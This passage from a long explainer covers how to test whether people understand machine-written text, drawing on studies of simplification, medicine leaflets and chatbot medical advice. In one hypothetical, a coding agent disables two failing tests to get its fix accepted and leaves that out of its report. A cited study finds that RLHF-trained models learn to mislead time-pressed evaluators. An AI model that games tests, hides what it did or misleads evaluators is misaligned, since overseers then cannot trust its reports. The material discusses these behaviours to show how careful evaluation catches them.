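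Grouping expressions is also different from knowing what they refer to. If the agent added "It was misconfigured", the software might correctly link "it" to "the gate", but a stranger still wouldn't know what the gate was. The original message mentions each of its seven things only once, so the software has nothing to group.

Other programs try to repair unclear references. In 2021, Choi and colleagues introduced a task called *decontextualization*, in which a program rewrites a sentence from a longer text so that it makes sense alone and keeps its original meaning. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (Dejl, Barry and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar step to find facts missing from a model's answer. A language model splits the answer and its sources into single statements, then rewrites each one to remove unresolved references such as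 "he" or "the event". Each statement has to make sense alone because a model then compares the statements in pairs without seeing the surrounding text.

A program that rewrites the agent's message can't work out from the message alone that "the flag" means strict_uploads. It might if it also had the session record, but someone would have to check the result. A rewrite that wrongly says "Switch on allow_uploads" is more dangerous than the original because it looks complete, so the reader has no reason to ask which flag is meant.

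A stand-alone sentence may also fail to help its reader. Replacing "he" with "Marvin" resolves the pronoun only for people who know who Marvin is. DUC's standard is stricter because it also requires the person's role to be clear. To find out whether a rewritten sentence meets that standard for newcomers, a tester has to ask them.

### One thing under several names

Agents sometimes call one file "the report", then "the document", then "the deliverable". Readers can understand each word and still not realise that all three refer to the same file.

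A new name for the same thing can also suggest something the writer didn't intend. Clark and Haviland give the example "Jake called Jess a Democrat. The insult made her bristle." To connect "the insult" with the first sentence, the reader infers that the writer considers "Democrat" an insult. A reader who sees "the deliverable" after "the report" may look for a reason for the change and conclude that the agent has produced a second file.

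A reader may not realize that the three labels refer to the same file. Questions about individual expressions will reveal this if the reader describes two different files, but a vague answer such as "the thing the agent wrote" fits all three labels and can hide the mistake. The tester can then ask whether each pair of expressions refers to the same thing. Three labels make only three pairs, but all seven expressions in the agent's message would make 21, so it is better to ask only about pairs that readers might confuse. The tester should include some pairs with different referents, or readers could get every question right by always answering "the same".

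The opposite problem occurs when one label refers to two things. If "the run" means tonight's build in one sentence and a test in the next, a search for inconsistent names won't catch it. The tester has to ask readers about each occurrence separately.

Writers don't have to repeat the full name every time, because a pronoun causes little trouble when only one referent fits. In technical writing, repeating the same noun is usually safer than using a synonym, because readers may think the synonym names something else.

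### Readers who already know

Naming everything in full can be tiresome for people who share the context. Clark and Haviland point out that conversations would become tedious if speakers spelled out every antecedent, and that listeners usually fill the gaps quickly and correctly. DUC's assessors also marked summaries down for repeating a name such as "Bill Clinton" where "he" would do. But avoiding repetition doesn't make references clear. The system that came last for referential clarity in 2006 came third for avoiding repetition, with an average score of 4.58 out of 5.

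One compromise is to explain a label once and then use the short form. The agent could write "the automatic upload check (the gate)" in the first sentence of a long report and "the gate" afterwards. This works when people read from the beginning. It is less useful for alerts and log entries, which people often open one at a time, so the agent has to explain the labels in each one.

A tester can check whether the compromise works by giving the short version to some newcomers and insiders and the full version to others. Insiders may score close to 7/7 for referent completeness on both versions, which leaves little room to detect a difference. The time they take to give a correct paraphrase is more informative because it can show whether the extra words slow them down.

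## What do comprehension questions measure, and what have they found?

A comprehension question measures whether a reader can get a particular piece of information from a text. In a paraphrase test, readers choose what to mention, so when someone leaves a statement out, the marker can't always tell whether they missed it or thought it too obvious to repeat. Asking about it directly removes that doubt. Questions are also quick to mark, which makes studies with thousands of readers practical. But readers learn from a question what to look for, and its wording can give away part of the answer.

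### Multiple choice, short answers and deleted words

In a multiple-choice test, well-chosen wrong options show how a reader went astray. Agrawal and Carpuat (2023), in *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?*, used questions from a collection called OneStopQA, in which the four options always follow the same pattern. One is correct, one is a plausible misreading of the relevant lines, one draws on something else in the passage, and one shows no sign of understanding. Suppose a tester follows this pattern and asks what the reader of the agent's message has to do before Friday:

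- switch on strict_uploads (correct)
- switch off strict_uploads (a plausible misreading)
- go back to last month's settings (a mix-up with another part of the message)
- restart the build server (no connection with the message)

These options include the name strict_uploads, which isn't in the agent's message. A reader who had no idea what "the flag" was could make a good guess from them, so the question would overstate how much they had learned from the message.

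Short-answer questions avoid this problem because readers have to supply the name themselves, but they take longer to mark, need an answer key, and depend on people's willingness to write. In pilot studies for *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues at Google (2025) tried free-text answers with people on a survey platform. Many answers were too brief to use, possibly because the participants had an incentive to finish quickly, and the team used multiple choice in the main study.

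In a deleted-word test, or cloze test, the tester removes words from the text, often every fifth one, and readers fill the gaps. The tester doesn't write questions, so can't favour one version of a text by asking easy ones. But many gaps test little more than grammar. Any fluent reader can complete "Flip the flag ___ Friday" with "before" or "by" without knowing what the flag is. Predictable words are also easier to fill in, so texts tend to score lower when they contain surprising facts, which are often the reason for sending a message.

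Questions in the same format can require very different amounts of understanding. In *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?*, Hwang, Kim and Lee (2025) had experts classify 776 statements that readers had to judge against a passage, most of them from English exams for Chinese students. The experts recorded how much of the passage a reader needed and how much the statement's wording differed from it. The table applies a simplified version of their scheme to the clearer rewrite of the agent's message. That rewrite says that tonight's automatic build will use last month's settings and that the reader must switch on strict_uploads before Friday 9 October.

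| What the reader has to do | Statement | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Match words | Tonight's automatic build will use last month's settings. | True |
| Recognise a paraphrase | The build that runs by itself tonight will have the previous month's settings. | True |
| Make an inference | Thursday is not too late to switch on strict_uploads. | True |
| Notice that the text doesn't settle the matter | The first upload attempt failed for the same reason as the second. | Not given |

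A reader can get the word-matching statement right by finding the same words in the message. To answer the "not given" statement, the reader has to check the whole message, so people who fill gaps with plausible guesses tend to get it wrong. A study that reports "80% correct" should also report how many questions were of each kind, because readers of a text can do well on word matching and badly on inference.

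### Allowing for guesses and prior knowledge

Someone who knows nothing will still get about a quarter of four-option questions right. The usual correction is

(p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here p is the share of correct answers and k is the number of options. If a reader answers 70% of four-option questions correctly, the corrected score is (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 60%. The formula assumes that readers either know an answer or guess at random. A reader who knew 60 answers out of 100 and guessed the other 40 would get about 10 of those 40 right by luck, for a total of 70.

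Readers often neither know the answer nor guess at random. Someone who can rule out two of the four options has a one-in-two chance of guessing correctly, so the formula overstates how many answers they know. A reader misled by the text will keep choosing the plausible misreading and may score below 25%, which makes the corrected score negative.

The formula also ignores what readers already knew. To measure that, a tester can give the questions to a control group that never sees the text. If this group scores 50% on four-option questions and readers score 70%, the text added 20 percentage points. The correction for guessing would put the readers' knowledge at 60% without showing how much of it came from the text. Random guessing accounts for only 25 of the control group's 50 points. The rest comes from general knowledge or from clues in the questions, such as a correct option that is longer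 than the others.

Researchers should draw both groups from the same pool and randomly choose who gets the text. A high score without the text is a reason to rewrite the questions. If the control group scores 90%, even a perfectly clear text can raise the score by only 10 percentage points.

Some researchers try to exclude prior knowledge in other ways. Guidroz and colleagues turned away people who reported a background in the subject. Säuberli, Deilen and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Comprehensibility Assessment of Simplified Texts among Persons with Intellectual Disabilities*, had two of the paper's authors check that the questions couldn't be answered from general knowledge alone. Neither team included a group that answered the questions without reading the text. This matters little when comparing two versions of a text, because random assignment spreads prior knowledge evenly between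 the groups, but it means we don't know how much of either group's score came from reading.

### Finding out what the machine left out

The tester can write questions from the machine's version of a text or from the original, but only questions from the original can expose omissions. For example, a medicine leaflet might tell patients to take a tablet with food and avoid grapefruit juice, and a program that simplifies the leaflet might drop the grapefruit warning. Readers may then correctly answer every question written from the simplified leaflet. A question written from the original, about which drinks to avoid, would reveal the omission.

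Questions based on the machine's version are still useful because they show whether readers understand what it says. When the questions are based on the source, the tester should first check which answers the machine's version contains, as with the statements in an answer key.

Agrawal and Carpuat tested nine automatic simplifications of news articles with questions based on the original text. They used 60 passages from 30 *Guardian* articles, each with three questions that people could answer from the original. They also tested the original and a version simplified by human editors, for 11 versions in all. The 112 readers, all native English speakers, each read six passages. They added a fifth option to the usual four, for questions that couldn't be answered from the passage.

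| Version | Correct | Wrong | "Unanswerable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.3% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Simplified by people | 77.2% | 8.3% | 14.4% |
| MUSS, supervised (best program) | 76.1% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 74.4% | 10.6% | 15.0% |
| ControlSup, aimed at grade 5 | 67.8% | 15.0% | 17.2% |
| KiS | 20.5% | 15.0% | 64.4% |

The program KiS, whose readers finished soonest in the timing study by Laban and colleagues, here cut the average passage from 137 words to 74, and readers marked almost two-thirds of the questions unanswerable. Agrawal and Carpuat found that it often deleted or invented material. A text can therefore be quick to read partly because it leaves out much of the information.

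The KiS result also shows that the correction for guessing fails when readers can choose "unanswerable" instead of guessing at random. With five options, chance is 20%, so a score of 20.5% corrects to about 1%, as if readers had learned nothing. But when they chose one of the four real answers, they were right 58% of the time.

Readers marked 14% of questions unanswerable with the best program's simplification, 14% with the human simplification and 12% with the original text. These similar figures weaken Agrawal and Carpuat's conclusion that even the best programs fail to preserve the original meaning. The researchers found that these questions required complex inferences, which may have made readers cautious. It is therefore hard to tell whether the best program's figure reflects lost meaning or ordinary caution.

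Small gaps between versions are also uncertain. Each version received 180 answers, one per question, so a score of 78% has a margin of error of at least 6 points either way. This is precise enough to separate KiS from the rest, but not to rank ChatGPT against the original. When a second group answered the questions on six passages, its agreement with the first was only moderate (a kappa of 0.437), which suggests that whether someone answers correctly depends heavily on who is reading.

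Säuberli and colleagues also wrote their questions without looking at the machine's output. The machine's version no longer contained the answers to 9 of the 48 questions, so they removed those questions from its results. This was reasonable for studying how hard the remaining text was to understand, but the comprehension score doesn't reflect that a reader who depended on the machine's version would have been unable to answer nearly one question in five. A study that removes such questions should report the number alongside the score, as this one does.

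### How much can simplification help?

Text that a language model has simplified can be easier to understand than the original, but the average gain in the largest of these studies was small. Guidroz and colleagues recruited 4,563 adults in the United States and gave each of them short texts from one of six subjects. A version of Google's Gemini model had simplified each text, with instructions to lose as little information as possible. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the original, the simplified version or both, and to answer questions with or without the text on screen. They wrote two questions for each of the 31 texts without seeing the simplified versions.

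With the text on screen, people who read the originals got 44.3% of answers right, and people who read the simplified versions got 48.2%, a difference of 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). Each question had five options, so after correcting for guesses, participants probably knew, on average, only about 30% of the answers with the originals and 35% with the simplified versions. The researchers suspect that people on a paid survey platform rushed, which would lower the scores for both versions.

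| Subject | Gain in correct answers |
|---|---|
| Medical research articles | 14.6 points |
| Finance | 5.5 points |
| Aerospace and computer science | 3.8 points |
| Law | 3.5 points |

Guidroz and colleagues report no gain in accuracy for biology or for literature and philosophy, but readers of the simplified versions were more confident in their answers in both subjects. The researchers conclude that increased confidence is a poor substitute for measuring comprehension.

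The medical result is the most striking, and the texts suggest that definitions of technical terms help explain it. The question with the largest gain, 38 points, was about what happens to the lungs of people with a disease that combines emphysema and fibrosis. The original uses the term "diffuse interstitial fibrosis", while the simplified version explains that fibrosis is scarring of the lung tissue and that emphysema damages the air sacs. Readers who don't know those words can't answer from the original, however carefully they read it, but a short definition gives them the information they need.

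But the medical figure comes from only five texts and ten questions. The confidence interval, from 8.7 to 20.6 points, accounts for variation between participants but not between texts, so five other medical articles could give a noticeably different result. *Toward Human-Centered Readability Evaluation* (İlgen and Hattab, 2025) describes some supporting evidence from a controlled study by Leroy and colleagues, in which simplified health texts raised correct recall from 33% to 59%. The largest gains were among people with less education or limited English.

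In the Google study, taking the text away before the questions lowered scores by up to about 9 points, but readers of the simplified versions still scored about 4 points higher, so simplification didn't just make answers easier to look up. The researchers used short excerpts because their pilots had shown that long texts could turn the test into a search for information. The results may not apply to a ten-page report, where finding the relevant paragraph is part of the difficulty.

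### Why the choice of readers changes the result

A test can miss a real difference between two texts if its readers find both easy. Säuberli and colleagues tested 12 German texts in three versions: the original, a simplification by professional editors, and a simplification by a program trained on the editors' work. Eighteen readers had intellectual disabilities and came from an educational programme in Austria. Another 18, mostly current or former students, had no cognitive impairment. Each text had four multiple-choice questions, and readers could look back at the text while answering.

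Readers with intellectual disabilities got 47.5% of answers right, and the comparison group got 92.8%. On 25 of the 48 questions, everyone in the comparison group answered correctly. Scores on those questions could not go any higher, so they could not show which version was clearer for that group, a problem researchers call a ceiling effect.

No participant read the same text twice, so the team needed a way to separate the effect of a version from the skill of the people who happened to read it. They used a Rasch model, which estimates the probability of a correct answer as

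probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

x = average level + reader's skill − question's difficulty − version's difficulty

For the comparison group, the editors' versions were easier than the originals by between 0.15 and 1.61 units of x, with 95% probability. If the true difference is 0.9, a reader with a 90% chance of answering correctly from the original would have a 96% chance with the editors' version, while a reader with a 50% chance would go up to 71%. An improvement is therefore much easier to detect among readers who are struggling.

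The program's versions were probably slightly harder than the originals for the comparison group. For readers with intellectual disabilities, they fell between the originals and the editors' versions in difficulty, although the differences were smaller. Säuberli and colleagues suggest that the students may have been more sensitive to errors in the machine's grammar and meaning. They also point out that they wrote the questions with only the originals and the editors' versions in mind, so the questions suited those texts better. The program predates current language models, and the team expected newer models to do better.

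A similar ceiling may explain why human simplification made no visible difference in Agrawal and Carpuat's study. Their readers were native speakers, while the simplified articles came from a website for people learning English. The study soundly tested whether simplification preserved meaning, but it couldn't show whether people who needed simpler text would benefit from it.

Skilled readers don't always score near the maximum, however. MIT News' *Even lawyers don't like legalese* reports that people without legal training recalled about 38% of what they read in legal documents and between 45% and 50% of plain-English versions. More than 100 lawyers did better on the same tasks, but they also recalled less of the legal versions (about 45%) than of the plain ones (more than 50%).

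### Finding out which wording causes the trouble

The simplification studies changed vocabulary, sentence structure and explanations all at once, so they can't show which change helped. *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2022) instead examined particular features of contracts. Its abstract, reprinted by beSpacific, describes two experiments with 184 people. They understood and recalled less of the excerpts with rare jargon, passive verbs, unusual capitals and center-embedded clauses than of the excerpts without them.

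A center-embedded clause interrupts the sentence around it. In a severance pay example from MIT News' *Objection*, a 22-word definition of "Total Payments" separates the subject, "any payment or benefit by the Company", from its verb phrase, "would be subject to excise tax". The plainer version finishes the sentence first, then gives the definition in separate sentences.

According to the abstract, center-embedding reduced recall more than other features did. Replacing "lessee" and "lessor" with "tenant" and "landlord" helped readers. MIT News reported that passive verbs and unusual capitals did not make the documents harder to understand, which is a stronger claim than the abstract makes.

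The same factor can also affect comprehension and recall differently. *What did I sign?*, an experiment on contracts, found that people with more experience of language understood more of what they read but did not recall more. Measuring only recall would have missed this advantage. The legal wording lowered both scores, and the experiment found no sign that it hurt inexperienced readers more than experienced ones.

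This method would suit the constructions that Clark, Martin and Mahowald counted in text from recent models. A tester could take a model's report and change only the stacked nouns, or only the nouns used as verbs. One group would read the original, another would read the changed version, and both would answer the same questions. If the scores matched, the tester could still check whether one group took longer.

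### Writing questions about an agent's report

A coding agent's report has no human-written original, so comprehension questions have to be based on the record of the agent's session instead. Suppose the record shows that the agent disabled two failing tests to get its repair accepted, but the message about the gate doesn't mention this. A question written from the record, such as "Did the agent change any tests?", would expose the omission, while questions written from the message would not.

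A simplified news article should keep most of what the original contains, but a session may produce thousands of lines that no reader needs. If questions were taken at random from the record, a good report would score badly for leaving out trivia, so whoever writes the questions has to choose what the reader needs to know, as with an answer key. The fifth option that Agrawal and Carpuat used also helps here, since readers can use it to mark questions the report doesn't answer.

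Without an original text, testers also lack the usual baseline. Guidroz and colleagues could compare a simplified article with the original, but few people would want to read the raw session record instead of a report. Testers can instead compare the report with one written by a colleague who has studied the record, or compare reports from two models. It is especially useful to have another group answer the questions without a report, because engineers may already know a good deal about the project.

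The size of the gains in these studies is a poor guide to how much readers would gain from clearer reports. Much of the improvement in the Google study probably came from defining medical terms, which any model that knows what "fibrosis" means can do. But defining "gate" or "flag" would not tell the stranger which gate or flag the agent meant. The evidence on center-embedding is more likely to apply to reports, because holding an unfinished sentence in memory is hard whatever the subject.

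The readers also differ, since an engineer whose release depends on a message has more reason to concentrate than someone completing a paid survey about lung disease. The models in these studies are also several generations old. To measure how well people understand current agents' reports, testers will need to recruit people who receive such reports, including some who are new to the project.

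## Can readers act on the text, and do they notice when they have misunderstood it?

Readers can act on a text when they can find the part they need, understand it and work out what to do. Medicine regulators test for all three, because a patient who misreads a leaflet may take the wrong dose. Whether readers notice their own mistakes is a separate question.

### How European regulators test medicine leaflets

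Companies that sell medicines in the European Union must show that the leaflet in the box reflects consultation with patients. The European Commission's *Guideline on the Readability of the Labelling and Package Leaflet* (2009) describes one way to do this, called user testing. Croatia's medicines agency, HALMED, still refers companies to the 2009 text in its *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the package leaflet* (2026).

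An interviewer sees each participant alone for no more than 45 minutes, with a full-colour copy of the leaflet. The company has already decided which information matters most and written about 12 to 15 questions with expected answers. The questions avoid the leaflet's wording and come in random order, so participants can't answer by matching words or reading straight down the page. Participants find the information, put it in their own words and describe what they would do. If the medicine comes in a complicated device, they can demonstrate using it on a dummy.

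The testing happens in rounds:

1. A pilot with three to six people checks that the questions work.
2. The company tests the leaflet, revises it and tests it on new people until a group of ten gives satisfactory results.
3. Ten more people read the same version, for a total of 20.

For each question, 90% of participants must find the information, and 90% of those must show that they understand it. This means 81% of participants must do both, which the guideline expresses as 16 people out of 20. Companies may not average across questions, so a high score on dosage can't make up for a low one on side effects.

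Scoring finding and understanding separately would also help with long machine-generated reports. Suppose a coding agent writes ten pages and puts the instruction about strict_uploads on page eight. Some readers will never reach it, and others will read it but not know what "the flag" refers to. Moving the instruction to the top helps only the readers who missed it.

The rule has two weaknesses. First, the 16 successful people need not be the same for every question. If a test had five questions and four different people failed each one, the leaflet would pass even though all 20 readers had missed something. Second, 20 people is a small group. If only 70% of patients would understand a particular point, a test of 20 people would still pass it about 24% of the time.

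The guideline describes user testing as a development tool, and small groups suit that purpose because the company can fix a problem before the next round. *European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) summaries for the public* (2013) describes one such test, which used four rounds of ten people to check a document explaining why regulators had approved a medicine.

Testing has not made every leaflet clear. According to RAPS, an organisation for people who work in medicines regulation, the Commission later concluded that the language was often too complex and the layout not always user-friendly. Older people and those with low literacy were particularly disadvantaged. *Update of the QRD template* (Buch, 2025), a European Medicines Agency presentation, lists better patient input into testing among the Commission's recommended improvements.

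### How US regulators test labels

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes requires similar studies for nonprescription medicines. Buyers may have no doctor to explain the label, so these studies come close to testing unaided readers. In *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010), the FDA asks companies to identify the messages with the greatest medical consequences and, before the study, set a target for each based on how serious a misunderstanding would be.

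The FDA also asks companies to allow for chance. A message passes only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the percentage of correct answers is above the target. A European company could pass a question with 16 correct answers out of 20, but with an FDA target of 80%, 19 would not be enough, because the interval would start at about 75%.

A study of a label for naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, shows why it matters what counts as one message. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a systematic review, reports results for 710 consumers:

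| What the reader had to get right | Share who did |
|---|---|
| Recognise a suspected overdose | 95.8% |
| Give the first dose | 98.2% |
| Call emergency services immediately | 90.3% |
| Check, give the dose and call | 81.1% |

The label met its targets on six of eight primary objectives, but almost one person in five got some part of the full sequence wrong. Someone trying to save a life has to complete every step, and so does a reader when an agent's message asks them to change a setting, restart a build and tell a colleague.

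High overall scores can also hide misunderstandings that put readers at risk. In a pilot study of a contraceptive label with 163 participants, at least 95% understood 10 of the 11 primary messages, but only 89% understood that people who have had a blood clot should not take the pill.

The FDA's advice on writing test questions would also suit tests of machine-generated text. It recommends asking about a scenario, such as whether a man with diabetes may take the medicine, and then asking "Why did you say that?" Without the second question, someone guessing yes or no would be right half the time. The FDA also warns against offering "talk to a doctor" as a multiple-choice option, because people who don't know the answer will choose it as the responsible option. In a test of the agent's message, readers who don't know the answer would choose "check with a colleague" for the same reason.

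The FDA also recommends including people with low literacy and reporting their results separately. It suggests identifying them with a reading test, because years of education are a poor measure of reading ability.

Even a good result on a comprehension test doesn't predict what people will do at home, and the FDA recommends separate studies of actual use. *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* describes studies in which more than 90% of people understood individual facts about omeprazole, a stomach medicine, and lovastatin, a cholesterol medicine. Deciding whether a medicine is suitable is harder, because buyers must combine several facts on the label with their own medical history. Success rates can be lower in studies of those decisions and of how people then use the product.

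### People using chatbots to decide what to do

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people have to act on a model's advice. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems, written as if the participant had the symptoms. Participants chose one of five responses, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they based that choice on.

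Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best response to each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each had a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a health website. Each group provided 600 responses.

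When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing a response, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

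The records of the conversations show where the relevant conditions went missing:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Misreading the final advice cannot explain the drop between the top two rows, because the model never gave the relevant condition. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out important information. In seven of those 16, the participant supplied more later. People without medical training may not know which symptoms matter, and a doctor would have asked about them.

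Some of the advice was also wrong or inconsistent. Two participants sent very similar messages describing symptoms of a bleed around the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room, so understanding and following that reply would have been more dangerous than ignoring it.

Misunderstanding may explain part of the drop between the middle and bottom rows, which comes from cases where the model mentioned a relevant condition but the participant left it out. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random.

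This doesn't show that participants misunderstood the model's words. Someone may understand "this could be gallstones" but not believe it, or be unable to judge it against the other suggestions. Bean and colleagues didn't ask participants to restate the advice, so their data can't separate these explanations. Part of the gap between models and people may also come from the scoring, which gave credit for any one relevant condition and so favoured longer lists.

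Participants could also ask the chatbot to explain its answers, so they were not reading without AI help. The study measured the whole exchange, including what people chose to tell the model.

A tester who wants to know why people fail can ask for a paraphrase before they act. The combination of the two results narrows down the cause:

| | Right action | Wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct paraphrase** | The reader understood and could use the text. | The reader disagreed, lacked the means to act, or followed advice that was wrong. |
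| **Incorrect paraphrase** | The reader guessed well or relied on outside knowledge. | The reader probably acted on a misunderstanding. |

Asking for the paraphrase may itself make people read more carefully. A second group that only performs the task would show how large that effect is.

Tests without people would not have predicted these results. The models sometimes scored over 80% on medical exam questions about a topic on which their users scored under 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. Its scores for naming conditions in each scenario were unrelated to people's.

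The data are from August to October 2024, and current models are much more capable. A newer model might ask better questions or give a single diagnosis. But the models in the study could already produce most of the correct answers, so more medical knowledge alone would not have closed the gap. The participants were also healthy volunteers working from a script. Real patients know their symptoms better, but may be frightened or in pain.

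### Do readers know how well they understood?

To study whether readers notice when they have misunderstood a text, psychologists have each person read several texts, rate how well they understood each one and then take a test on it. If people judge themselves accurately, they should do best on the texts they rated highest. Prinz, Golke and Wittwer (2020), in *How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?*, combined many such studies and found an average correlation between ratings and test scores of about 0.24, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

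Readers' ratings of their own understanding only weakly predict their scores. If ratings and scores both follow a bell curve, a reader who feels they understood one text better than another will have scored higher on it only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Averaging ratings over many readers reduces noise but doesn't correct a mistake that the readers share. *Public Understanding of Risk and Benefit of Mifepristone* describes a randomised trial in which 311 women each read one of three texts about a drug used for abortions. The texts were the FDA's, a vendor's, and a "decision critical" one that focused on what people need to know to make a choice.

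| Average score | FDA | Vendor | Decision critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| How readable participants found it | 4.21 | 3.63 | 4.25 |
| Comprehension test | 5.40 | 5.50 | 6.34 |
| How well it supported the decision to use the drug | 3.95 | 4.13 | 4.39 |

Participants rated the FDA text as readable as the decision-critical text but understood it significantly less well. They found the vendor's text harder to read than the FDA's but understood the two about equally well. A company choosing by readability ratings alone would have had no reason to prefer the decision-critical text to the FDA's.

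When participants rated how well each text supported their decision, their ratings ranked the texts in the same order as the comprehension scores. With only three texts, that could be a coincidence. But it makes sense that asking about a specific use would prompt people to think about what they had learned, while asking about readability might only prompt them to recall how easy the sentences were to read.

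### Do readers notice when the machine is wrong?

A reader may fully understand an explanation and still not notice that it is false. Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), on tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation even when it was wrong.

Training can make a model's mistakes harder for people to notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models using rewards based on human approval. Evaluators with limited time then approved more answers, although the models had not improved at the tasks. On questions about long passages, the evaluators accepted wrong answers 24 percentage points more often than before the training. Some developers have tried training models to write answers that are easier to check.

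More recent experiments suggest that the effect of an explanation depends on the task. In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 students to solve visual puzzles in which one picture was missing from a pattern. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their own answer each time. The explanation was either text written by a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the picture that influenced the AI.

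| | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made students more accurate but no more confident. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

The team then gave ten puzzles to each of 100 other students, split into five groups. One group worked without AI. The AI's answer was wrong on four of the ten puzzles. In a separate experiment, 80 students answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, again with an AI that was wrong four times out of ten. In the table, "errors caught" means that a student rejected a wrong AI answer and chose the right one.

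| Task and type of help | Errors caught | Correct answers | Clarity rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, model's explanation | 16.2% | 57.0% | 3.50 |
| Puzzles, stated probabilities | 37.5% | 60.5% | 4.42 |
| LSAT, model's explanation | 47.5% | 72.5% | 4.40 |
| LSAT, expert's explanation | 36.2% | 55.5% | 3.70 |
| LSAT, stated probabilities | 35.0% | 47.0% | 3.74 |

In the puzzle experiment, students who saw the AI's probability for each answer caught more than twice as many errors as those who read an explanation. The paper's original version presented this as evidence that fluent explanations mask errors, and reported a p-value below .001 for the differences between groups. But it gave nearly the same test statistic for errors caught as for overall accuracy, which suggests a mistake in the analysis.

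The current version, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance*, is more cautious. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), a blog post comparing the two versions, dates the revision to 18 August and reports a p-value of .055 across the four groups that had AI help. If the four kinds of help were equally good, differences at least this large would turn up about 5.5% of the time. That is just above the usual 5% threshold, so the experiment neither establishes nor rules out a difference.

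The percentages also come from small numbers. Each group had 20 students, and each student saw four wrong answers, so 16.2% is 13 errors caught out of 80 and 37.5% is 30 out of 80. Students who worked without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles, so many who doubted the AI's answer probably couldn't find the right one. The measure counts them as having missed the error.

On the LSAT questions, readers gave the most correct answers and caught the most errors when they saw the model's explanations. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation is easier to check against a written argument than against a picture. They also point out that the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong LSAT answers, which made the probabilities less useful there. The two experiments differed in several ways, so they can't show which difference mattered.

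The original version concluded that ratings of clarity and trust poorly predict performance. Its table doesn't support this well, since students in both experiments gave the most correct answers with the help they found clearest. The stronger evidence comes from the 27 students whose confidence rose while their accuracy stayed the same.

The length of an explanation may matter too. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman and colleagues, 2026) varied it and concluded that length alone did not reliably improve people's accuracy. Accuracy depended on whether the explanation was correct, because people often repeated its errors. Wang and colleagues cite a narrower result from the same research, that people detected errors in the AI's reasoning more accurately with medium-length explanations than with shorter or longer ones. The two accounts are compatible, but the narrower result is a weak basis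 for telling developers how long explanations should be.

### What ratings are useful for

Ratings show how people experience a text, which matters because someone who finds an agent's reports tiresome may stop reading them, even if they would do well on a test. Low ratings can also help a tester find a confusing passage. However, high ratings don't show that readers understood the text. In the US government's letter test, every veteran called the letter clear, including those who misread it. Repeated prompts have the same limitation, because people ask again only when they notice a problem.

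Confidence ratings can help predict what people will do. When the 27 students in the puzzle experiment disagreed with the AI, those least confident in their own answer switched to the AI's 81.8% of the time, while the most confident switched 35.9% of the time. These rates don't show whether the students or the AI were right, but they suggest that a confident misreading will be hard to correct with a later message.

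Ratings are most useful alongside a test. After each answer, the tester can ask how sure the reader is and then count the confident wrong answers. Suppose 20 newcomers read each of two versions of the agent's message and say what they would do with strict_uploads. Six readers of version A get it wrong, and all six are sure they are right. Eight readers of version B get it wrong, but seven of them say they would check first. Version A scores better on comprehension, but six of its readers would change the wrong setting or switch it the wrong way, compared with one reader of version B.

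Evaluators should not rely on ratings alone to decide which of two texts people understand better, and training a model on ratings is risky. The model can raise its rating by explaining more clearly or by sounding more certain, and the rating doesn't distinguish between the two.

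## Can formulas or AI judges stand in for human readers?

Formulas and AI judges can help a tester compare large numbers of texts, but the evidence so far doesn't support using either in place of unaided readers. Testing 2,000 messages on 20 readers each would produce 40,000 paraphrases to mark, while a program can score the same messages in minutes. Its scores are useful only if they rise and fall with people's understanding, but most studies check them against something else, such as ratings, school grades or reading times.

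### Readability formulas

J. Peter Kincaid and his team developed the Flesch-Kincaid grade level for the US Navy in 1975. It turns the average length of sentences and words into an American school grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

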